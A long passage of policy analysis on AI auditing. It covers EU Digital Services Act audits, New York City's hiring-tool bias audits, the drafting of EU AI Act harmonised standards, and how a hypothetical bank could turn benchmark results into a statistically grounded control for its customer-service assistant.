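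X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round, though changing is legal and some EU audit rules require it periodically.

In the second round, auditors also applied the rules on overall opinions loosely. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any single duty, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

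According to Albert, by December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold conclusions in this way. It had instead used its own powers, fining X €120 million that month for breaking transparency rules. It later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA. On 4 December it began collecting views for an evaluation of the law, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions to examine, but audits are not among them.

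The criteria for protecting minors became firmer in July 2025, when the Commission published guidelines on the subject. Most companies now compare their own processes with these guidelines, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The guidelines may have made that judgement easier to defend, but FTI had already failed X without any such guidelines. Some companies had yet to publish their 2026 reports by 1 December, so it is too early to say whether other auditors have become stricter.

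### A measure without a pass mark in New York

DSA auditors have to say whether a platform complied, often without an agreed measure. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, prescribes a calculation but no passing result. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

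The main result is the impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. For group B in the earlier hiring example, it was 0.75. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in a pool of 800 applicants means fewer than 16 people. The exception is sensible because small samples give erratic ratios. However, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, found that published audits omitted 20% of the ratios under this exception, mostly those of indigenous groups.

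Local Law 144 does not penalise a poor result, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and go on using the tool. Publishing it is still a legal risk, because other discrimination laws apply and a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant who sues.

The employer also decides, in practice, whether the law covers its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies use the same résumé-scoring software. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, and the other reverses those weights. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant can't tell which company that is.

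### What job seekers could find

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits as job seekers might. Each spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers in case they had missed anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both.

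The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the rules. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour.

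The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that equally, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the threshold. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

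None of this proves that employers hid bad results, though they had a reason to. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The law was also only a few months old. But published audits were still scarce a year later, when Gerchick et al. (2025) tried to collect them all. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

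New York's common formula makes two published ratios easier to compare than two DSA opinions, but readers cannot tell how many worse ratios employers have not published. The published ratios therefore do not give a meaningful picture of hiring tools across the city.

### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

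*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance blog RiskTemplate, reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had missed. The department had found one. If the figures are right, two public bodies applied the same law and reached very different results. The state's 17 cases were only potential violations, and many such cases would be hard to settle because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

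DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. RiskTemplate counts 13 recommendations and says they push the department to look for violations itself. The department had relied on complaints, which few applicants could make without knowing that an employer used a covered tool.

There seems to have been no confirmed amendment to the law, or penalty under it, in 2026. In August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as a sign of where regulation of AI in employment was heading. Stricter enforcement would probably lead employers to publish more ratios, but an employer with a ratio of 0.75 could still comply just by publishing it.

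## How the EU AI Act is being turned into standards

The EU's AI Act sets general goals and relies on technical standards for the detail, whereas New York's hiring law prescribes a formula. Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk AI system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. European standards bodies must turn such phrases into requirements that a company can follow and somebody else can check. By October 2026, they had finished this work for only one part of the law, which covers how a company manages quality.

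### From a legal requirement to a harmonised standard

The Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. The imaginary hiring tool from earlier would therefore be high-risk, and its vendor would be the "provider", the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name.

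Most of the requirements leave the vendor with questions like these.

| Area | What the Act requires | What the hiring vendor still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Any remaining risk must be acceptable | How many wrongly rejected applicants are too many |
| Data | Data must be relevant and sufficiently representative | Which groups to count, and what population to compare them with |
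| Human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | Whether a recruiter who spends ten seconds on each CV is overseeing anything |
| Accuracy | The level must be appropriate | Which measure to use and what score is enough |
| Robustness | The system must cope with errors and faults | How far a score may move when an applicant rewords a CV |
| Cybersecurity | The system must resist attempts to manipulate it | Which attacks to test, such as instructions hidden in a CV |

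Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into product law and left the technical details to standards. The Commission requests these standards from one or more of the recognised European standards organisations. For AI, it asked two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and sent a revised request in June 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas: the six in the table plus logging, information for users, quality management and conformity assessment.

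A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had seven officials registered for this work. They explain the law to the drafters and point out problems early, but do not write the standards.

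When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and the request. If the standard satisfies both, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but then it must show by other means that it complies with the law.

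The Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC for this review. It says a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. This is close to what ISAE 3000 means by reliable criteria. The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

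The arrangement resembles the one for GAAP, except that the SEC recognised FASB as a standard setter, while the Commission approves each standard separately. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after approval, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

### Outside assessors and self-assessment

A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, but in most cases it may do this itself. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, distinguishes three situations:

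- For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, exams and credit, the provider carries out an internal check. No outside assessor takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the provider may choose between an internal check and an outside assessor, known as a notified body. It has this choice only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use the notified body.
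- For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves a notified body.

The hiring vendor would therefore compare its own tool with the requirements, write the documentation and sign a declaration that the tool complies. No independent party reaches a conclusion, so this is not assurance. Authorities can investigate later, but until they do, the standards are the main limit on the vendor's judgement. A vague standard does more harm here than in an audit, where an outsider would at least question the vendor's interpretation.

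### The first harmonised standard

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026, the first standard to support the Act. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. Following the standard did not yet give a company a legal presumption of conformity. The Commission provided that presumption through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that on 19 October the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Journal.

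The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, is thus about how a provider organises its work. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so it could hardly be about anything else, despite the checklist's preference for requirements on products.

If the hiring vendor follows EN 18286, the authorities must presume that it has an adequate quality management system, but not that its training data are representative or its tool is accurate, because those duties are in other articles. The standard's legal effect is therefore narrower than CEN-CENELEC suggests in its notice when it says that the standard "changes everything".

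### Why the Commission did not use ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit, and European bodies can adopt them in full. So it examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing management-system standard, could cover Article 17, and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in what each management system is for.

ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which a company considers in relation to its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the hiring vendor is considering selling its tool in a new country, the risks under ISO's definition include disappointing sales and the chance of doing better than planned. Under the Act's definition,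 the vendor's sales are irrelevant, and the risks include the chance that the tool wrongly rejects applicants whose CVs differ from those in its training data.

The difference is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to consider the consequences for individuals and society. But the company sets its own limits on risk, so it could run an excellent management system by that standard and still accept a risk that the Act would not allow.

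The two standards also differ in purpose. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, while EN 18286 is for providers and starts from legal requirements. The contents page of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, lists early clauses on identifying regulatory requirements and on a strategy for complying with them.

Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate do not have to start again. According to *BS EN 18286:2026*, the page on the new standard from the British standards body BSI, they can use a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in companies using both standards, but the two do overlap, since records, internal audits and named responsibilities are useful under either.

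### The standards still in draft

The standards that would describe how a system should behave are not ready. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, lists the quality management standard as the only one published in response to the Commission's request. The rest, which cover risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development.

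JTC 21 has published 18 standards in total and has 35 in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The published documents include technical reports on data governance and environmental sustainability, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. None of these specifies how accurate a high-risk system has to be.

The only harmonised standard in force covers quality management, so none yet sets a minimum accuracy for an AI system or a maximum gap between groups. The remaining drafts could still do so, but the wording of the Act suggests that providers will choose the figures. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires the system's instructions to state its accuracy and the metrics used. A provider could define its own threshold, meet it and publish the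 result, much as it could under ISO/IEC 42001.

The lack of a figure also has a practical reason. The Commission asked for standards that apply across sectors, and a single accuracy figure would make no sense for exam scoring, credit rating and surgical robots alike. A general standard could still settle a lot without one. For example, it could require every hiring vendor to report both the ratio of selection rates and the equal opportunity difference, calculated in the same way, so that employers could at least compare tools.

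Standards for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots, are further off. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act, as the Parliament's researchers point out.

### How missing standards delayed the law

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and then the August 2025 deadline set by the revised request, although the duties on most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced measures to speed up the drafting.

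The European Commission soon decided that this would not be enough. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November, would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. It is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

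| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Missing standards were only part of the cause. A draft of the law from the Council of the EU (2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" first among the problems, and the Parliament's researchers add that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. But providers probably could not have used the standards in August 2026, because even EN 18286 had no legal effect until October.

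In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. Someone who thinks the demands are right but too vague could also say that the delay solved nothing.

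Because the dates are fixed, the rules will also start whether or not the standards are ready. The first standard took about 41 months from the original request to its citation, and the hiring vendor's duties begin less than 14 months after that citation. The vendor would also want time to apply a new standard before the law takes effect. In October 2026 the Commission proposed ways to speed up European standard-setting, but these would have to take effect quickly to help with the drafts already under way.

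As a fallback, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41, which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the standards from CEN and CENELEC fell short. It also said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could reach companies sooner, but would not give them the same legal protection.

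### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to make affiliations, minutes and working papers public, and to have consultants name their clients.

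The Commission replied that it could not disclose information it did not have. The platform that JTC 21 uses shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct for meetings also restricts what participants can reveal about who the others are or whom they represent.

On dominance, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. An independent may be a consultant with industry clients, and the campaigners wanted to know about such ties. Headcounts are also a poor measure of who has the time to write drafts. Other facts also count against the complaint: an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and a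 consumer association has experts in every group.

In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this, but says the ruling covers a standard only once its reference is published in the Official Journal, which excludes drafts. On that reading, the public has a right to see EN 18286 now that the Journal cites it, but not the minutes that would explain why the drafters chose one requirement over another.

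The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) published Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho's request for more openness. Anjinho wants the Commission to use the means it has to press the standards bodies to be more open, and she made several non-binding suggestions.

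Open drafting matters to auditors as well as campaigners because, under ISAE 3000, criteria from an expert body count as established only if the body followed a transparent process. Citation in the Official Journal probably makes up for some secrecy in the drafting, since it gives the standard legal force. But it would not help a practitioner explain to a rejected applicant why the committee chose a particular measure of fairness.

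### Process standards and postponed choices

One argument for starting with process is that benchmarks can go out of date faster than standards are written. FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated in about a third of the time between the Commission's first request and a cited standard. A rule requiring providers to choose suitable tests, record the results and repeat the tests after each major change would outlast any such benchmark.

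The pace of AI is a good argument against writing particular tests into standards, but a much weaker one against specifying what to measure. The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, and people can still apply it to software that did not exist then. The choice between that rule and the equal opportunity difference does not depend on which model the vendor uses this year, so a committee could not use the pace of AI to justify declining to choose.

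The process standard, EN 18286, was also slow, reaching the Official Journal fourteen months after the extended deadline. It still arrived before the standards on accuracy and bias, which suggests that experts agree more easily on procedures, though perhaps only because they can do so while keeping their own views of what is fair.

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. The legislators wrote "appropriate" in the Act and left its meaning to be defined in the standards. If the standards then require each provider to define its own thresholds, a vendor of hiring software will decide how much unfairness is acceptable in its own product and then certify that it has met that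 limit.

There is a reasonable case for keeping such decisions away from JTC 21, because its members are unelected engineers, consultants and campaigners, and the public often cannot find out who employs them. That is a reason for the Commission or the legislators to choose the measure, perhaps through common specifications, and let the committee work out how to calculate it. The vendor has the weakest claim to choose the measure, because it profits from the result.

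## Why benchmark results are hard to use as company controls

Until somebody sets common limits, a company that uses AI has to set its own and check that it stays within them. To do this it needs controls, which are defined actions that each have an owner, a frequency and a record. A benchmark score is hard to use as a control because it only describes how a model did on one test.

A hypothetical bank has a customer-service assistant that answers questions about fees in a million conversations a month. The assistant combines a supplier's language model, the bank's instructions to it (the prompt) and a search tool that finds passages in the bank's fee schedule. The managers want to be able to say that the assistant "does not give wrong fee information". The supplier has sent them a research report in which the model scores 96% on a public question-answering benchmark.

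| What the bank needs | What the research report contains |
|---|---|
| A named system: this model version with this prompt, search tool and fee schedule | The name of the model and perhaps the test settings |
| A threshold for an acceptable result | A score and a place in a ranking |
| An owner who answers for the result | The names of the researchers |
| A frequency, such as monthly and before every change | The date of one test |
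| A record of what staff tested, found and did | The method and the overall results |
| An action if the test fails | Nothing |

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, separate three decisions that people often run together: what to assess, how to measure it and what result is good enough. The benchmark's designers made the first two for their own purposes. The bank still has to make the third.

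The paper draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. One worked on a team that measured "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer. The team chose this measure because colleagues objected to it least. She asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The best answer she got was that the team would monitor trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

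Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, often because they could not tell whether a low score came from the prompt, the search tool or the model. The sample is small and came partly through professional networks, so the exact proportion means little.

### Where the score and the bank's problem differ

The bank's customers use the model only through an assistant that also includes a search tool. If the search tool retrieves last year's fee schedule, the assistant may tell a customer that an overdraft costs $25 when it now costs $30, even though the model read the page correctly. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models inside commercial products on 94 tasks from seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.6, but an 11-point gap from the surrounding software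 alone is a good reason to test the whole assistant.

The benchmark's questions also have little to do with this bank's fees. Even within AlphaEval, scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. None of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed used the standard benchmark suites to evaluate a finished product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Several used public rankings to choose which models to try, which seems sensible.

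A good average could hide poor answers about payments abroad, just as the transcription tool's overall score of 90% hid its 70% on phone calls. The average also gives the same weight to a $2 mistake about a replacement card and a $2,000 mistake about repaying a mortgage early.

Benchmark results also go out of date when the bank changes its fees, its staff rewrite the prompt, or the supplier replaces the model. Even a better model can make a product worse. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes a team that had to keep old models running beside new ones because its software depended on how the old ones behaved.

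Finally, a ranking doesn't show whether any model is good enough to launch. If a rival model scores 94%, the bank has a reason to try the 96% model first, but both might misquote fees too often, or both might be accurate enough. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes following capability benchmarks with a separate check of reliability, human oversight and cost before a company deploys an AI agent.

### Defining a wrong answer and a tolerance

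The bank has to define "wrong fee information" before counting errors. It might count a conversation as an error if the assistant states an amount, condition or date that differs from the fee schedule in force for that customer's account. Leaving out a condition that would make the customer pay more should count too. The metric is the number of these conversations divided by the number of conversations in which a customer asks about a fee.

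An assistant that refused every fee question would score perfectly on this metric. NIST (2025) avoids this problem by defining a "guardrail violation" to cover withholding permitted information as well as releasing prohibited information. The bank should likewise measure how often the assistant fails to answer a fee question that the schedule answers, and set a separate limit for these failures.

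No test can show that the assistant never makes a mistake, so the managers also need to set a tolerable error rate. They choose 0.1% of conversations, which allows 1,000 errors a month if there are a million conversations. If the average error cost a customer $15, the bank could refund the monthly total of $15,000. It might want a limit of 0.01% for mistakes that cost a customer more than $500.

The managers cannot determine from statistics whether 1,000 misinformed customers are acceptable. A comparison with the bank's telephone staff would help, since they also misquote fees. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) recommends such a baseline for AI that replaces human work, but notes that baselines are hard to standardise because AI does tasks differently from people.

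### What a test without failures can show

If the assistant answers 300 fee questions without an error, the standard-error formula for benchmark scores gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the assistant never makes mistakes. The rule of three gives a better estimate, putting the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* when there are no failures in *n* independent trials.

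The rule follows from the chance of a lucky result. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would get through 300 conversations without an error only about 5% of the time.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound | Errors per million conversations at that rate |
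|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

The last column shows how many errors a month the bank cannot rule out, rather than how many it should expect. After 3,000 clean trials, the assistant could be making close to 1,000 errors a month, or far fewer.

Trials are independent only if an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. Suppose staff wrote 300 questions in ten wordings each, for a total of 3,000. An assistant that got the rule on student overdrafts wrong would probably fail all ten versions of that question, so the results would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials. A random sample of real conversations is better, and it also reflects what customers ask.

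The bank also cannot repeat the test until the assistant passes. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, but a more than 50% chance of doing so at least once in 14 attempts.

A test that allows no errors can also often fail good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the tolerance, would complete 3,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time. With 20,000 trials, the bank could allow up to 12 errors and still support the claim "under 0.1%", and the same assistant would pass about 79% of the time.

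Larger samples cost more to check. At two minutes each, 20,000 conversations would take people about 670 hours to review, roughly a month's work for four full-time staff. An AI judge would be cheaper but would miss some errors. If it caught only 80% of them, 3,000 trials with no detected errors would support a claim that the error rate is under 0.125%, instead of under 0.1%. People would still have to check some of the judge's work to estimate the share of errors it catches.

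Methods for making benchmarks cheaper to run do not solve this problem, because they aim to estimate an average. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. On average, the score from 200 well-chosen questions, 38.5% of the full test, was within about one percentage point of the full result. That is accurate enough to detect when an agent gets clearly worse, but one percentage point is ten times the bank's tolerance.

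### The control and the audit record

The bank can now write its control.

| Part | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Release 14 of the assistant, with the exact versions of the model, prompt, search tool and fee schedule |
| Metric | Share of fee conversations with a wrong or missing amount, condition or date |
| Tolerance | Under 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Sample | 20,000 fee conversations a month, chosen at random, or about 670 a day |
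| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Frequency | Monthly, and before any part of the system changes |
| Action after 0–12 errors | Keep the assistant running, and correct each error with the customer |
| Action after 13–28 errors | Have staff approve answers about the affected fees until a new sample passes |
| Action after 29 or more errors | Switch off fee answers and send customers to staff |

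Thirteen errors in 20,000 is a rate of only 0.065%, but it falls in the middle range because it does not show whether the assistant's true error rate is above or below 0.1%. Twenty-nine errors would suggest that the true rate is above 0.1%, since an assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would make at least that many only about 3% of the time.

Spreading the sample over the month takes no extra work and catches sudden failures. If the bank raised a fee and the assistant kept quoting the old one in 5% of conversations, a single day's sample would contain about 33 errors. The owner could then act after about 1,700 customers had received the wrong figure, instead of 50,000 by the end of the month.

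The bank could also prevent some errors, for example with software that blocks any answer containing a dollar amount that is not on the fee schedule. It would still need the monthly sample, because an answer can quote a real fee for the wrong account.

For an audit, the bank has to keep the version numbers, the error-counting rule, the sampling method, the conversations, the reviewers' decisions and the owner's actions. The record for March might show 15 errors, nine of them about student accounts. It might also show that on 2 April the head of customer service had staff approve all answers about those accounts, that an engineer found the search tool was retrieving an old page and removed the page two days later, and that a new sample of 20,000 conversations contained six errors.

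An outside auditor could regrade some of the March conversations and check that nobody had left out awkward ones. They might then conclude that the control worked, since the bank found a problem and followed its own rules. But they could not support a claim that the March error rate was under 0.1%, because the best estimate is 0.075% with an upper bound of about 0.12%. An auditor certifying the bank's management system would care mostly about whether the control worked, while a customer might care more about the error rate.

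### What crosswalks match

One of the bank's business clients might ask whether this control follows NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide, while another asks about ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A crosswalk, which is a table matching related requirements or recommendations in two documents, can help the bank use the same records for both.

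NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider of the crosswalk between NIST's framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Measure 2.3 of the framework recommends that companies measure a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which they will use it. The crosswalk matches this with the ISO/IEC material on data quality and on operating and monitoring an AI system. Map 1.5 recommends that a company decide and document its risk tolerance, and the crosswalk matches this with a general clause on planning.

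From these matches, the bank's staff would know where to file the monthly results and the 0.1% tolerance, but not whether 0.1% is strict enough or how many conversations to check. A competitor that tolerated errors in 2% of conversations and checked 50 a month could file its results under the same headings.

The crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cannot supply a threshold for acceptable risk because neither document contains one. NIST states in *Framing Risk* that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves companies to define a reasonable one where no guidelines exist. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company set its own limits.

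NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. Its staff check that a crosswalk represents the NIST framework accurately, but errors about the other document can remain. For example, the crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001 labels section B.2.2 "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another.

NIST has also suggested actions that are closer to controls. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, lists some of them, including reporting how long a company takes to respond to faults and repair them. The list also includes setting some thresholds and alert procedures, but companies have to choose the figures.

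More specific rules do not seem close. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those removals would not add a threshold. In its outline for a possible international standard on AI testing, NIST did not expect to recommend particular methods in detail because they were changing too quickly.

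NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) acknowledges that a standard without thresholds may last longer, but warns that governments and the public cannot then assume that compliant companies have managed their risks acceptably.

### How companies test the AI they use

Few companies seem to have a control like the bank's. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues studied AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Finance and banking was one of the most common fields.

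Of the 20 teams, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing two versions with different users. The other five had built their own test sets. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling the data could take months. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on people to check the output and 52% used an AI judge, with many using both.

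Human review can be a good control. An engineer who approves each repair an agent suggests will stop many mistakes. But checking a million conversations a month at two minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours. Some teams took a more practical approach: an AI judge sent doubtful answers to experts, and people also checked a random sample of the rest. This is fairly close to the bank's method, though the paper does not give the teams' tolerances.

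Lu and colleagues later surveyed 27 companies with AI products, out of 50 they had invited through a startup accelerator, from December 2025 to January 2026.

| Practice or view | Companies (of 27) |
|---|---|
| No explicit criteria for evaluating the product | 7 |
| Only a small set of model answers, which staff inspect by hand | 9 |
| A structured test set with automated testing | 3 |
| Developers do the testing as a side task | 19 |
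| Little or no confidence that an update improves the product | 19 |

These were mostly young companies, and a large bank would probably do better. Both surveys also relied on companies' own reports, and respondents to the first came largely through its authors' networks and events. Still, both found formal testing uncommon, even among companies that already had customers.

Van der Maden and colleagues also found that informal testing was common. Twelve of their 19 interviewees started with "vibe checks", which meant trying the product and judging whether the answers seemed right. The researchers defend this as a necessary response to unpredictable systems, and it can reveal things a fee metric would miss. In one case, a young Black woman found a chatbot patronising, which its developers had not noticed. But an auditor cannot repeat one person's impression. One interviewee had a method closer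 to a control, linking every test to a written requirement so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met.

### Audits that resemble evaluations

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon reviewed what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other AI systems. Such an audit might find that the bank's search tool was retrieving an old page.

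A literature review on AI auditing searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 65.5% proposed or described an audit method without applying an existing one. The documents contained more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 different qualities, such as fairness and robustness. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

The reviewers compared this work with audits in aerospace, which require independent auditors, a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system for system-wide faults. The AI audits met only the last condition, and the reviewers had chosen them partly for that reason. Over half the documents did not identify the auditor. Some also treated a model's results as results for a whole system, including one audit of software for detecting skin cancer. The reviewers concluded that these audits "more closely resemble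 evaluations than formal audits".

The review covers published research and may miss commercial work, since audit firms have little reason to publish their methods. Its search is also two years old. The review still suggests that a bank looking for an established way to audit its whole assistant would not have found one in the research literature.

### Letting each company write its own tests

Companies could write their own tests, as the bank did. They know their products and customers, and a fee test written for one bank would be useless to a hospital. NIST supports this approach. In August 2026 it published a draft guide, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until 6 October. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations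 instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

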